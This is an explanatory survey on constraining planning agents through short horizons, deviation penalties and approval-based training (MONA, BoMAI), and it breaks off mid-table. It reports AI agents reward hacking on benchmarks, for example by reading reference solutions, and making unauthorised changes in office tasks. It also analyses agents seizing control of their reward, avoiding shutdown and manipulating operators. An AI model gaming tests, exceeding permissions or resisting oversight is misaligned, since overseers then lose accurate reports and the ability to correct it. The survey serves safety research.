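# Short planning horizons and penalties for deviation as safety constraints on planning agents

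## Planning agents, imperfect rewards and the constraints considered here

A planning agent is a system that chooses its actions by their expected later consequences. Some planning agents search through possible futures, as a chess program does. Others have learned in training to take later consequences into account without any visible search. Designers steer such an agent with a reward, a number that scores what it does, but the reward almost never measures exactly what they want. An agent that maximises it can therefore choose plans that score well but do harm.

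One response to an imperfect reward is to improve it. Another is to keep it and change how the agent pursues it. Researchers have tried three main ways of doing the second: counting reward from only a few future steps, penalizing the agent for departing from a trusted way of acting, and penalizing it for changing the world. All three can be described in the same simple mathematical framework.

### States, actions and returns

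Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from the far side of a room, and a vase stands directly between the robot and the cup. At each time step t, the room is in a state sₜ (the positions of the robot, cup and vase) and the robot takes an action aₜ (a step in some direction). The next state depends on both, and possibly on chance. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of each next state make up a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

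Since an action may pay off only later, what the agent maximises is a sum over time, the return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 17, and with γ = 0 it counts for nothing. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the total.

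The return can also be written as J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a), where μ is the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action. This form is useful because two policies that act in almost the same way can end up in very different states.

The robot now gets 50 points for reaching the cup and loses one point per step, with no discounting. These are the values in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments laid out like chessboards. The straight route takes five steps, breaks the vase and scores 45. The way round takes seven steps and scores 43. A robot that maximises its return therefore breaks the vase, because the straight route scores two points more.

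### The proxy reward and the true reward

The robot's designers cared about the vase but left it out of the reward. The reward they wrote down is the proxy reward, R̃. The true reward, R, reflects what they want. If a broken vase costs ten points of true reward, the straight route is worth 35 and the way round is still worth 43, so the two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders. Leike and colleagues built this difference into several of their environments, where the agent learns from a visible reward and the experimenters grade it on a second function that it never observes. Outside a test environment, nobody has the second function. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car it would have to cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else, some of which is hard to measure and all of which is hard to weigh.

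*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that an incomplete proxy is rarely harmless. It defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Suppose a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, all equally worth cleaning. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. Rewarding it for the attic alone is, because the proxy then ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. When all policies are considered, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

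This standard is strict because a proxy fails it if a harmful improvement exists anywhere, even one that an actual agent might never find. Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser standard that is closer to how people choose proxies. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations a familiar "base policy" visits, and reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. The policy that maximised average speed had self-driving cars block the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps did not move at all, and high average speed no longer meant short commutes.

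### Reward hacking and side effects

The usual terms for these failures come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely read list of research problems. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward did not cover. The broken vase is an example, since the proxy has no term for vases and breaking one does not lower the robot's score. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers would reject. If the robot gets its 50 points when a camera registers a cup on the table, it could hack the reward by holding up a photograph of a cup. In reward hacking, the reward covers what the designers care about but measures it wrongly, whereas with side effects it leaves out something they care about.

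The distinction is not sharp, since the formal definitions above cover both the vase and the photograph. In each case the proxy reward goes up and the true reward goes down. But the distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a penalty for disturbing the room might save the vase but would do little about the photograph, which disturbs almost nothing.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call reward hacking multi-step when it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a robot might cross the room to point the camera at a poster of a cup, and then collect the points. If it instead held up a photograph already in its hand, the hack would be single-step.

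Current AI agents do both kinds of thing, at rates that vary widely with the model and the test environment. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a benchmark task. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the audit confirmed reward hacking on 24% of the compared tasks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 73% for its later Fable 5, and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% (GPT-5.1) to 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol), then fell to zero (GPT-6 Astra). A common method was to read the reference solution in the project's version history. These percentages cover only tasks the models passed, on a benchmark where the answers were sometimes accessible. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark that also counts failed trials, found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across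 fourteen models.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested for side effects by giving eleven language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. More than half of the cases came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an action the user had not requested, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. The benchmark counts breaches of permission, many of which would do no damage.

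### One objective, three places to change it

The constraints in this field mostly take the form

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ · D

where D measures something the designers want kept small and λ, a number of zero or more, is the price per unit.

Limiting the planning horizon changes J and leaves out D. The agent counts only the first h steps, or uses a small γ. An objective that counts only the next step or the next few is called myopic. If pointing the camera at the poster takes ten steps before any points arrive, a robot that counts eight steps has no reason to begin. In the vase example, a robot with a horizon below five steps stands still because neither route reaches the cup in time. With a horizon of five or more steps, it takes the straight route. It does not go round the vase at any horizon, so this constraint is aimed at long schemes and gives no general protection against side effects.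 A robot that stands still is also useless, so proposals of this kind usually add an approval reward, which is an overseer's advance judgement of how useful an action will be.

The second family makes D a distance between the agent's policy and a baseline policy, a trusted or familiar way of acting. For the robot this might be the way human porters cross the room. Language models make heavy use of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trains against a reward learned from people's judgements, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, write the standard objective as the average of

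r(x, a) − β · log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) )

where x is the prompt, a is the response, π_ref is the model before this training and β plays the part of λ. A response that the earlier model would rarely have given has to earn its place with a higher reward. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of what the baseline would do, pursue the same end without a penalty term.

The third family compares states of the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form as the specified reward minus λ times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state, such as the state had the agent done nothing. Because the task itself changes the world, λ has to be high enough to deter side effects but low enough to let the agent do the task. For example, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues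 (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write that the penalty should stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a little time, but not from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

The robot could lose λ at the end for each object that is not in the state it would otherwise have been in. The straight route moves the cup and breaks the vase, so it earns 45 − 2λ. The way round only moves the cup, so it earns 43 − λ. Standing still earns 0. The robot therefore breaks the vase if λ is below 2, does nothing if λ is above 43, and takes the way round, as intended, if λ is in between. That range is wide here because the example has two objects and a clear way to count them.

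### Measuring the distance between policies

Two distances recur in work on baseline policies. Write π₀ for the baseline. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and the chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ( π(a) / π₀(a) − 1 )

Both are zero when the policies agree and infinite if the agent does something the baseline never does. With the natural logarithm, KL is measured in nats.

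Let the robot have two actions, straight on or round, and let the baseline go straight on 1% of the time. If the agent goes straight on half the time, then KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats, and χ² = 0.5 × (50 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.505 − 1) ≈ 24.3. Other cases work the same way:

| Baseline goes straight on | Agent goes straight on | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
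| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.61 | 99 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 9.21 | 9,999 |

In the last two rows, making the action a hundred times rarer under the baseline only doubles the KL penalty for always taking it, but raises the χ² penalty about a hundredfold. A strong enough incentive can therefore outweigh the KL penalty for an action the baseline almost never takes, but may not outweigh the χ² penalty. Either distance can also compare occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, so that it reflects which states the policies reach.

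### Where the ideas come from

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), a manuscript dated 2015, made an early proposal for penalising impact. The AI would maximise U = u − μR, where u represents its task, R here measures its impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Impact was measured against a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on.

Amodei and colleagues discussed the idea in 2016 under the name "impact regularizer", along with its difficulties. A penalty on distance from the starting state gives the agent a reason to resist all change, including changes made by people. It is better to compare with the state that would result if the robot were passive, but a robot that suddenly goes passive while carrying a heavy box is not safe. They suggested starting from a known safe policy and improving on it, an approach similar to later work on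 baseline policies.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested penalising influence, so that a cleaning robot would avoid bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to spill it. It considered measuring influence by empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry into the future state of the world. This measure fails because it counts a button that cuts the power to a million homes as only one bit, and because an agent could lower its score by destroying a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. More recent measures such as attainable utility track how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals.

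The other two families have more mixed origins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) traces limited optimisation to Herbert Simon's "satisficer" of 1956, which takes the first option that is good enough. By 2020 researchers were using a KL penalty to train language models that summarise text. Myopic training with an overseer's approval builds on proposals from 2014, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it on language-model agents in 2025.

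### What the constraints cost

None of these constraints depends on the true reward. They restrict plans based on how long the plans take to produce results, how unusual they are or how much they change, so they can also count against good plans that are slow, unusual or large. Suppose the robot can reach the cup in three steps, without harming anything, through a service door that the porters almost never use. A penalty for departing from the porters' habits is as large for using the door as for an equally rare walk through the vase.

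Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer approving moves in advance would have had no reason to reward it. Blocking the move would have weakened AlphaGo's play without making it any safer, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is only a proxy, the overseer may not be able to tell whether a baffling plan is a discovery or an exploit, so a constraint that forbids surprising harm also forbids surprising success.

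Constraints in each family can also limit useful learning or behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common way of keeping a learned reward accurate during training, and notes that it also limits how much the model can learn. Lindner and colleagues observe that impact can be neutral or good, and a penalty on its size applies to those impacts too. Shah and colleagues expect quantilizers to reduce performance too much to be worth using. They add that, apart from myopic training with approval, most of the limited-optimisation methods they review had not been tried in frontier systems, so how much those methods would reduce performance was still a guess.

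## How the planning horizon changes an agent's incentives

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for as long as it works on its task. It could instead spend ten steps seizing control of the system that awards its points. It would earn nothing during those ten steps and 2 points per step from then on. Whether seizing control is worthwhile for the agent depends on how it weighs future points.

### Discounting and hard cut-offs

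With a discount factor γ, the task gives 1 point per step and is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Seizing control gives 2 points per step but starts ten steps later, so it is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). The agent therefore does better by seizing control when γ¹⁰ exceeds 1/2, or γ exceeds about 0.933. If control gives 100 points per step, γ¹⁰ only has to exceed 1/100, or γ about 0.631.

Discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards but never brings it to zero, so a large enough reward makes up for any delay. By a common rule of thumb, an agent's horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is less than three steps when γ = 0.64. Such an agent still gains from a ten-step takeover if control yields 100 points per step.

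An agent with a hard horizon counts rewards from the next H steps in full and ignores any that come later. The task is then worth H points, and seizing control is worth 2(H − 10) once H is above 10, so seizing control is worth more than the task only when H exceeds 20. If H is 10 or less, seizing control earns nothing within the horizon, however large the later reward.

| Points per step after seizing control | It pays when γ exceeds | Shortest hard horizon at which it pays |
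|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.933 | 21 steps |
| 10 | 0.794 | 12 steps |
| 100 | 0.631 | 11 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 11 steps |

Discounting makes slow schemes less rewarding, and a hard cut-off removes the incentive to pursue them, but neither does much to deter fast ones. If seizing control takes two steps instead of ten, an agent with a ten-step horizon gets 16 points from it and only 10 from the task. A safe horizon therefore has to be shorter than the least time the agent would need to do serious harm, which depends on how capable it is. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an essay on short-sighted agents, raises this difficulty, saying that a fixed time limit should help but nobody knows how to choose it.

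The agent's incentives also depend on whether the horizon moves with it. Suppose the agent replans at every step, looking ten steps ahead. It will never begin the ten-step takeover. But if an accident leaves it six steps into the takeover, control is only four steps away. Finishing is then worth 12 points, compared with 10 for the task, so the agent finishes. If the ten steps are instead a fixed episode after which nothing counts, an agent six steps in has only four steps left. It would need all four to gain control, so it gains nothing by continuing.

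Shortening the horizon can also make an agent behave worse before the horizon is short enough to make it safer. An agent with a ten-step horizon ignores a fine that arrives after twenty steps, and it will use up supplies that it needs later. A long horizon would be best if the reward were perfect, so the case for a short one depends on the reward being wrong in ways that an agent with a long horizon could exploit.

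### POWER and the discount factor

The example simply assumed that control pays. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how often it does when the reward could be almost anything. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

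Here V* is the largest discounted return the agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into something like a reward per step and keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

Their main example is an agent at a fork with three exits. One exit leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with a state ℓ, where the agent can stay. From ℓ it can also hop to a neighbouring state, but it cannot stay there and has to come straight back. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. Call one of them r. If every state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, then:

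POWER(shutdown) = 1/2

POWER(ℓ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

POWER(r) = 2/3

The average of one random draw is 1/2, and the average of the better of two draws is 2/3. In the shutdown state the agent has no choice of state, so its power is 1/2. From r it can move to the better of two states and stay there, so its power is 2/3. From ℓ it can reach the better of two states only on every other step, and it spends the remaining steps at ℓ. Its power at ℓ therefore falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12, about 0.58, at γ = 1. A one-step agent has as much power at ℓ as at r, and the advantage of r grows with the horizon.

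Having more power in a state does not by itself give the agent a reason to go there. At the fork, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward of the next state. The rewards of the first states on the left and right come from the same distribution, so each state is equally likely to be the better one, regardless of which states follow. Turner and colleagues make this point about left and right, and the same reasoning applies to shutdown. With uniform rewards, each of the three exits is best for a third of all reward functions.

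At γ = 1, the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. If rewards are uniformly distributed, going right is then best about 47% of the time, going left 29% and shutting down 24%. A one-step agent does not avoid shutdown to keep later options open, because it considers only its next reward. It may still avoid shutdown if, for example, that reward is higher when it stays on.

The theorems extend this beyond uniform rewards. Shuffling a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues say that one action "tends to" be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the other. Their result for every γ from 0 to 1 covers an agent choosing between two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after the other, with only the names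 of some states swapped, the action with more futures tends to be optimal. In the example, the right-hand room contains such a copy of the left-hand room. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments.

At γ = 1 the requirement is weaker, because only the agent's possible long-run outcomes have to match, not the routes to them. Optimal policies therefore tend not to settle in any one particular state for ever. An agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If turning left would soon kill the player, but by turning right the player could still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes, most reward functions favour turning right, including many unrelated to the game's score.

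Turner and colleagues prove less for γ just below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave it to future work to show that such actions also tend to be optimal there, and only conjecture that optimal policies then tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. This further proof is needed because the action that leads to more POWER is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of their small environments, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to one with POWER 2/3, but when rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, north-east is the better choice two times out of three.

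### Do the theorems predict what agents will do?

The theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that irregular randomness can break the symmetries. They do not take their results as proof that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

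The word "most" also needs care because it counts every shuffle of a reward function equally, while designers do not pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase in a room, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. The reward of the cup-fetching robot described earlier is an exception, because the robot scores two points more by taking the straight route and breaking the vase. A designer needs to know about one particular reward, and what holds for most shuffled rewards is weak evidence about it.

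Thorstad (2026) develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent maximises its own values, not a shuffled version of them. If its values favour shutdown, most shuffled versions would not, but this matters only if training could easily have produced one of those versions instead. The theorems do not address whether it could.

Thorstad also questions counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this conclusion would give designers an easy way to make the agent harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states is weak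 evidence of whether an agent will avoid shutdown, because that number depends on what the modeller chooses to call a state.

Even if agents prefer to keep their options open, that is far from showing that they would disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money helps with almost any goal, but most people would not rob a bank to get it because they care about other things too. Thorstad also cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

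These are strong objections to using the theorems as forecasts about arbitrary agents. They matter less when the reward is known, as in the ten-step takeover, where the incentive comes from the reward itself and doesn't depend on counting states or shuffling rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This is consistent with the takeover example, where raising the prize from 2 to 100 per step lowers the threshold for γ from 0.933 to 0.631.

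The argument so far assumes that the agent maximises its reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) regards power-seeking as proved or measured in small settings, but treats it as an open question whether frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. It adds that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Training on short-term rewards might also produce an agent with long-term aims, a separate problem that a later section covers.

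### BoMAI: an episode that ends before the door opens

An agent that maximises a reward signal has an incentive to take control of the people and machines that deliver its reward, because it could then give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design for an agent that would gain nothing by doing this, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

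The computer that runs BoMAI is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards in the current episode and gives later episodes no weight. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining exchanges get a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it.

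BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot act there until the door opens. By then, all the rewards BoMAI is maximizing are fixed, so in the language of causal diagrams, it has no control incentive over the outside world. This design improves on a plain limit of H steps because it also removes the incentive for plans that work quickly. Even a plan that would take over the world in one second cannot start until after the last reward that counts.

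But BoMAI has to learn how its situation works. It keeps many candidate models of the world, weighs them by how well they have predicted events so far, and plans with the most probable one. To help it learn, a human mentor sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to let the mentor act.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of BoMAI asking the mentor for help tends to zero. They also prove that its predictions become accurate in the limit under both the mentor's policy and its own, and that its reward per episode ends up at least as high as the mentor's, which they call human-level intelligence. The proofs assume that BoMAI's candidate models include the true environment and that the policies it considers include the mentor's. To be confident of that, one might have to include every computable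 function. BoMAI would then have to simulate the whole world alongside a vast number of alternatives, which no real computer could do.

The safety proof also has to account for two ways BoMAI could interpret its reward, either as the number the operator types or as the number stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI's experience fits both interpretations equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second might have a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that would alter the stored number.

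Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to simulate an episode. For each extra cell of memory a model uses, they multiply its initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that keeps it frozen until the episode ends, so a small β makes BoMAI favour the second kind.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. The evidence for the second assumption is thin. They looked at above-median entries on a leaderboard for game-playing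 and control agents, and found that the agents used more memory in larger environments. This makes it plausible that bigger systems take more memory to model, but it does not show that the assumption holds for every such model.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run. For the period before BoMAI settles on benign models, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to plan anything elaborate. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still relies on this argument. That order of learning is a reasonable guess, but the proof does not establish it.

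The box also doesn't make BoMAI's answers correct. BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, so whether they are true affects its reward only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, such as by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the previous proposal. They worry more that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside the box, but they argue that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. However, an operator who always does nothing outside gets no use out of BoMAI, and one who acts on a persuasive but mistaken plan can do a lot of damage, even if BoMAI had nothing to gain from it.

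### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, BoMAI's lead author, later applied the argument about horizons to policy in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). He and his coauthors argue that the greatest danger comes from agents that plan over a long horizon much better than people do. If such an agent's goal is to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the loop when it can. They extend the argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general.

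Cohen and colleagues mainly propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting. They prefer a ban to a safety test because they doubt that a test would work. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary of the article from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Cohen was a fellow, explains that a tester would have to find out whether a system would try to escape human control without giving it the chance to do so.

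The proposal depends heavily on the words "sufficiently capable". As the two-step takeover showed, a capable enough agent can do harm within a short horizon, while a weak agent may plan years ahead without being able to seize anything. The horizon may also be hard to inspect. A regulator can read a discount factor written into a program, but an agent that learned to plan during training may not contain such a number.

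*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) also raises the concern that tests may not reveal how an agent will act, because it might behave well until a set date after deployment. As its title indicates, though, the paper proposes regulating agents by how far they operate autonomously. That may be easier to check, because it depends partly on how people deploy an agent, not just on what the agent has learned.

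### What a short horizon costs

In the opening example, the agent could instead spend the ten unrewarded steps building a better tool that doubles its output, and the numbers would be the same. A ten-step horizon therefore rules out building the tool as well as the takeover, because the agent considers only when rewards arrive, not how it obtains them.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove how badly an agent with a short planning horizon can perform. They construct a series of forks for an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task lasting H steps. Each fork has a good path and a decoy, and neither gives any reward for the first k steps. On the next step, the good path gives R_max, the largest reward available, and the decoy gives nothing. Both paths then lead to the next fork.

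At each fork, the agent sees only zeros on either side. Once it is a step further along, the reward would be in view, but it can no longer change paths. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent breaks ties in favour of the decoy, so it earns nothing in the whole task. The best policy takes the good path every time, so the shortfall is

R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 101 steps, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead can miss 20 rewards, and one that looks 10 steps ahead can miss 9.

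This is a worst case that depends on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that chose at random between equal paths would collect about half the rewards. But if the decoy gives a tiny immediate reward, the result no longer needs ties, because an agent with a k-step horizon prefers the decoy at every fork, however large the later reward is.

Wang and colleagues also tested language-model agents that answer questions by following links through a database of facts. They compared step-by-step agents, which picked each link by its immediate score, with agents that first simulated some steps ahead. On one set of complex questions, averaged over four models and two agent designs, accuracy was 59.8% for the step-by-step agents and 66.5% for agents with simple lookahead. A fuller planning method, which also used the simulated outcomes to revise its estimates of earlier choices, reached 71.8%. When the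 experimenters planted first steps that looked attractive but led to poor results, the step-by-step agents took them 55.6% of the time, compared with 23.6% for agents with simple lookahead. The step-by-step agents recovered from a first mistake in 5.4% of cases, compared with 22.4% for agents with simple lookahead.

These experiments limited how far ahead the agents looked, but did not change which rewards they were meant to pursue. An agent with a deliberately short horizon would have the same problem, because it gives no weight to rewards beyond that horizon, even those it can foresee. An approval reward at the fork could make up for some of the loss, provided the overseer can tell the good path from the decoy before either has produced any reward.

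## Training for one step at a time with an overseer's approval

A short planning horizon stops an agent from starting useful long tasks as well as harmful schemes. Google DeepMind's Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) keeps a one-step objective but guides the agent through longer tasks by adding an approval reward for each action. This reward is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action is.

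### How the objective changes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return, so training passes later rewards back to the actions that led to them. If a scheme pays off at step ten, the agent becomes more likely to take the nine steps that set it up, whether or not anyone understands why they work. A one-step objective counts only the reward for the current action aᵢ in state sᵢ, which is the same as setting γ to 0. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues keep this one-step objective but give the reward two parts:

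rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, which the environment gives for the action itself, and rᴬ is the approval reward.

Suppose the cup-fetching robot could walk to the camera, point it at the poster and then collect 50 points on every later step. An agent with a long horizon would do this. Under MONA, the overseer judges each step by the points the robot would still earn if it then fetched the cup properly. The robot loses one point per step. The first step of the seven-step route round the vase leaves six to go, so the overseer expects 50 − 6 = 44 more points. A step towards the camera takes the robot further from the cup and leaves eight to go, so the overseer expects 42. Subtracting one point for the step itself gives totals of 43 and 41, so the robot heads for the cup.

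The overseer in this example has never thought about the poster, but a step towards the camera still looks like a detour. MONA's main advantage over correcting the reward is that it doesn't depend on somebody noticing the bad behaviour first. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. MONA is meant to keep the agent within that area, and better tools for overseers widen it.

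The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer's estimates, not from outcomes the agent experienced in training. For this to hold, the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Within that limit, the approval could come from a person's scores, a model trained on people's judgements, a hand-written rule or another AI system. It could also be slow to produce, since during training an overseer could commission a research project before scoring a single step.

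### Approval-directed agents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". A goal-directed agent instead chooses actions by their outcomes. For example, a goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move its operator would rate most highly, even if the operator would not see that another move is stronger.

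Christiano argued that giving up the stronger move would make mistakes less dangerous. If designers give a goal-directed agent a slightly wrong goal, it may work against them and conceal the problem. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent will probably just do careless work, and people will notice. This argument is weaker if the agent is good at finding actions the overseer wrongly rates highly, a possibility Christiano also raised.

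MONA turns this proposal into a way of training language-model agents. David Lindner, who helped develop it, told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the ideas had been around for years and that the team arrived at its formulation by asking how to implement them. Lindner also thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback is more or less MONA already, because developers typically use it to optimise one chatbot response at a time. MONA makes more difference for agents that take many steps. A developer might let an agent work for an hour and have someone judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

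### What the agent still has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. One variable is marked as the agent's decision and others as utilities, the quantities the agent maximises. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could raise its objective by controlling that variable. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a diagram with a single decision, there can be a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a utility.

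In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action aᵢ affects the state it leads to, which the diagram labels sᵢ. That state affects the next one, and so on, and each state affects the reward at its own step:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

In ordinary reinforcement learning, all the later rewards are utilities, so the agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode. In MONA, the only utilities for aᵢ are the reward and the approval for that step, which it reaches only through the paths aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ. Later states still depend on the action, but no path leads from them to a utility. A MONA agent therefore has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ but not over any later state or reward, which is the paper's Theorem 3.1.

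The proof takes only a few lines because the important assumption is already in the diagram, which has no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval, that arrow exists and so does the incentive. Even when the theorem applies, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a human rater think that a bad action will turn out well.

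A missing incentive does not guarantee good behaviour either. A model might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged, and Richard Ngo has objected that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent, which a later section discusses. An agent could also take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step happens to pay well by itself. Farquhar and colleagues could not rule this out, and even found an exception to the simpler claim that a longer horizon leads to a higher return. In their example, the agent chooses once between two paths. With the rewards that Lindner gave Filan from memory, the totals are:

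| Steps counted | Upper path (1, −10, 100) | Lower path (−1, 10, −100) | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
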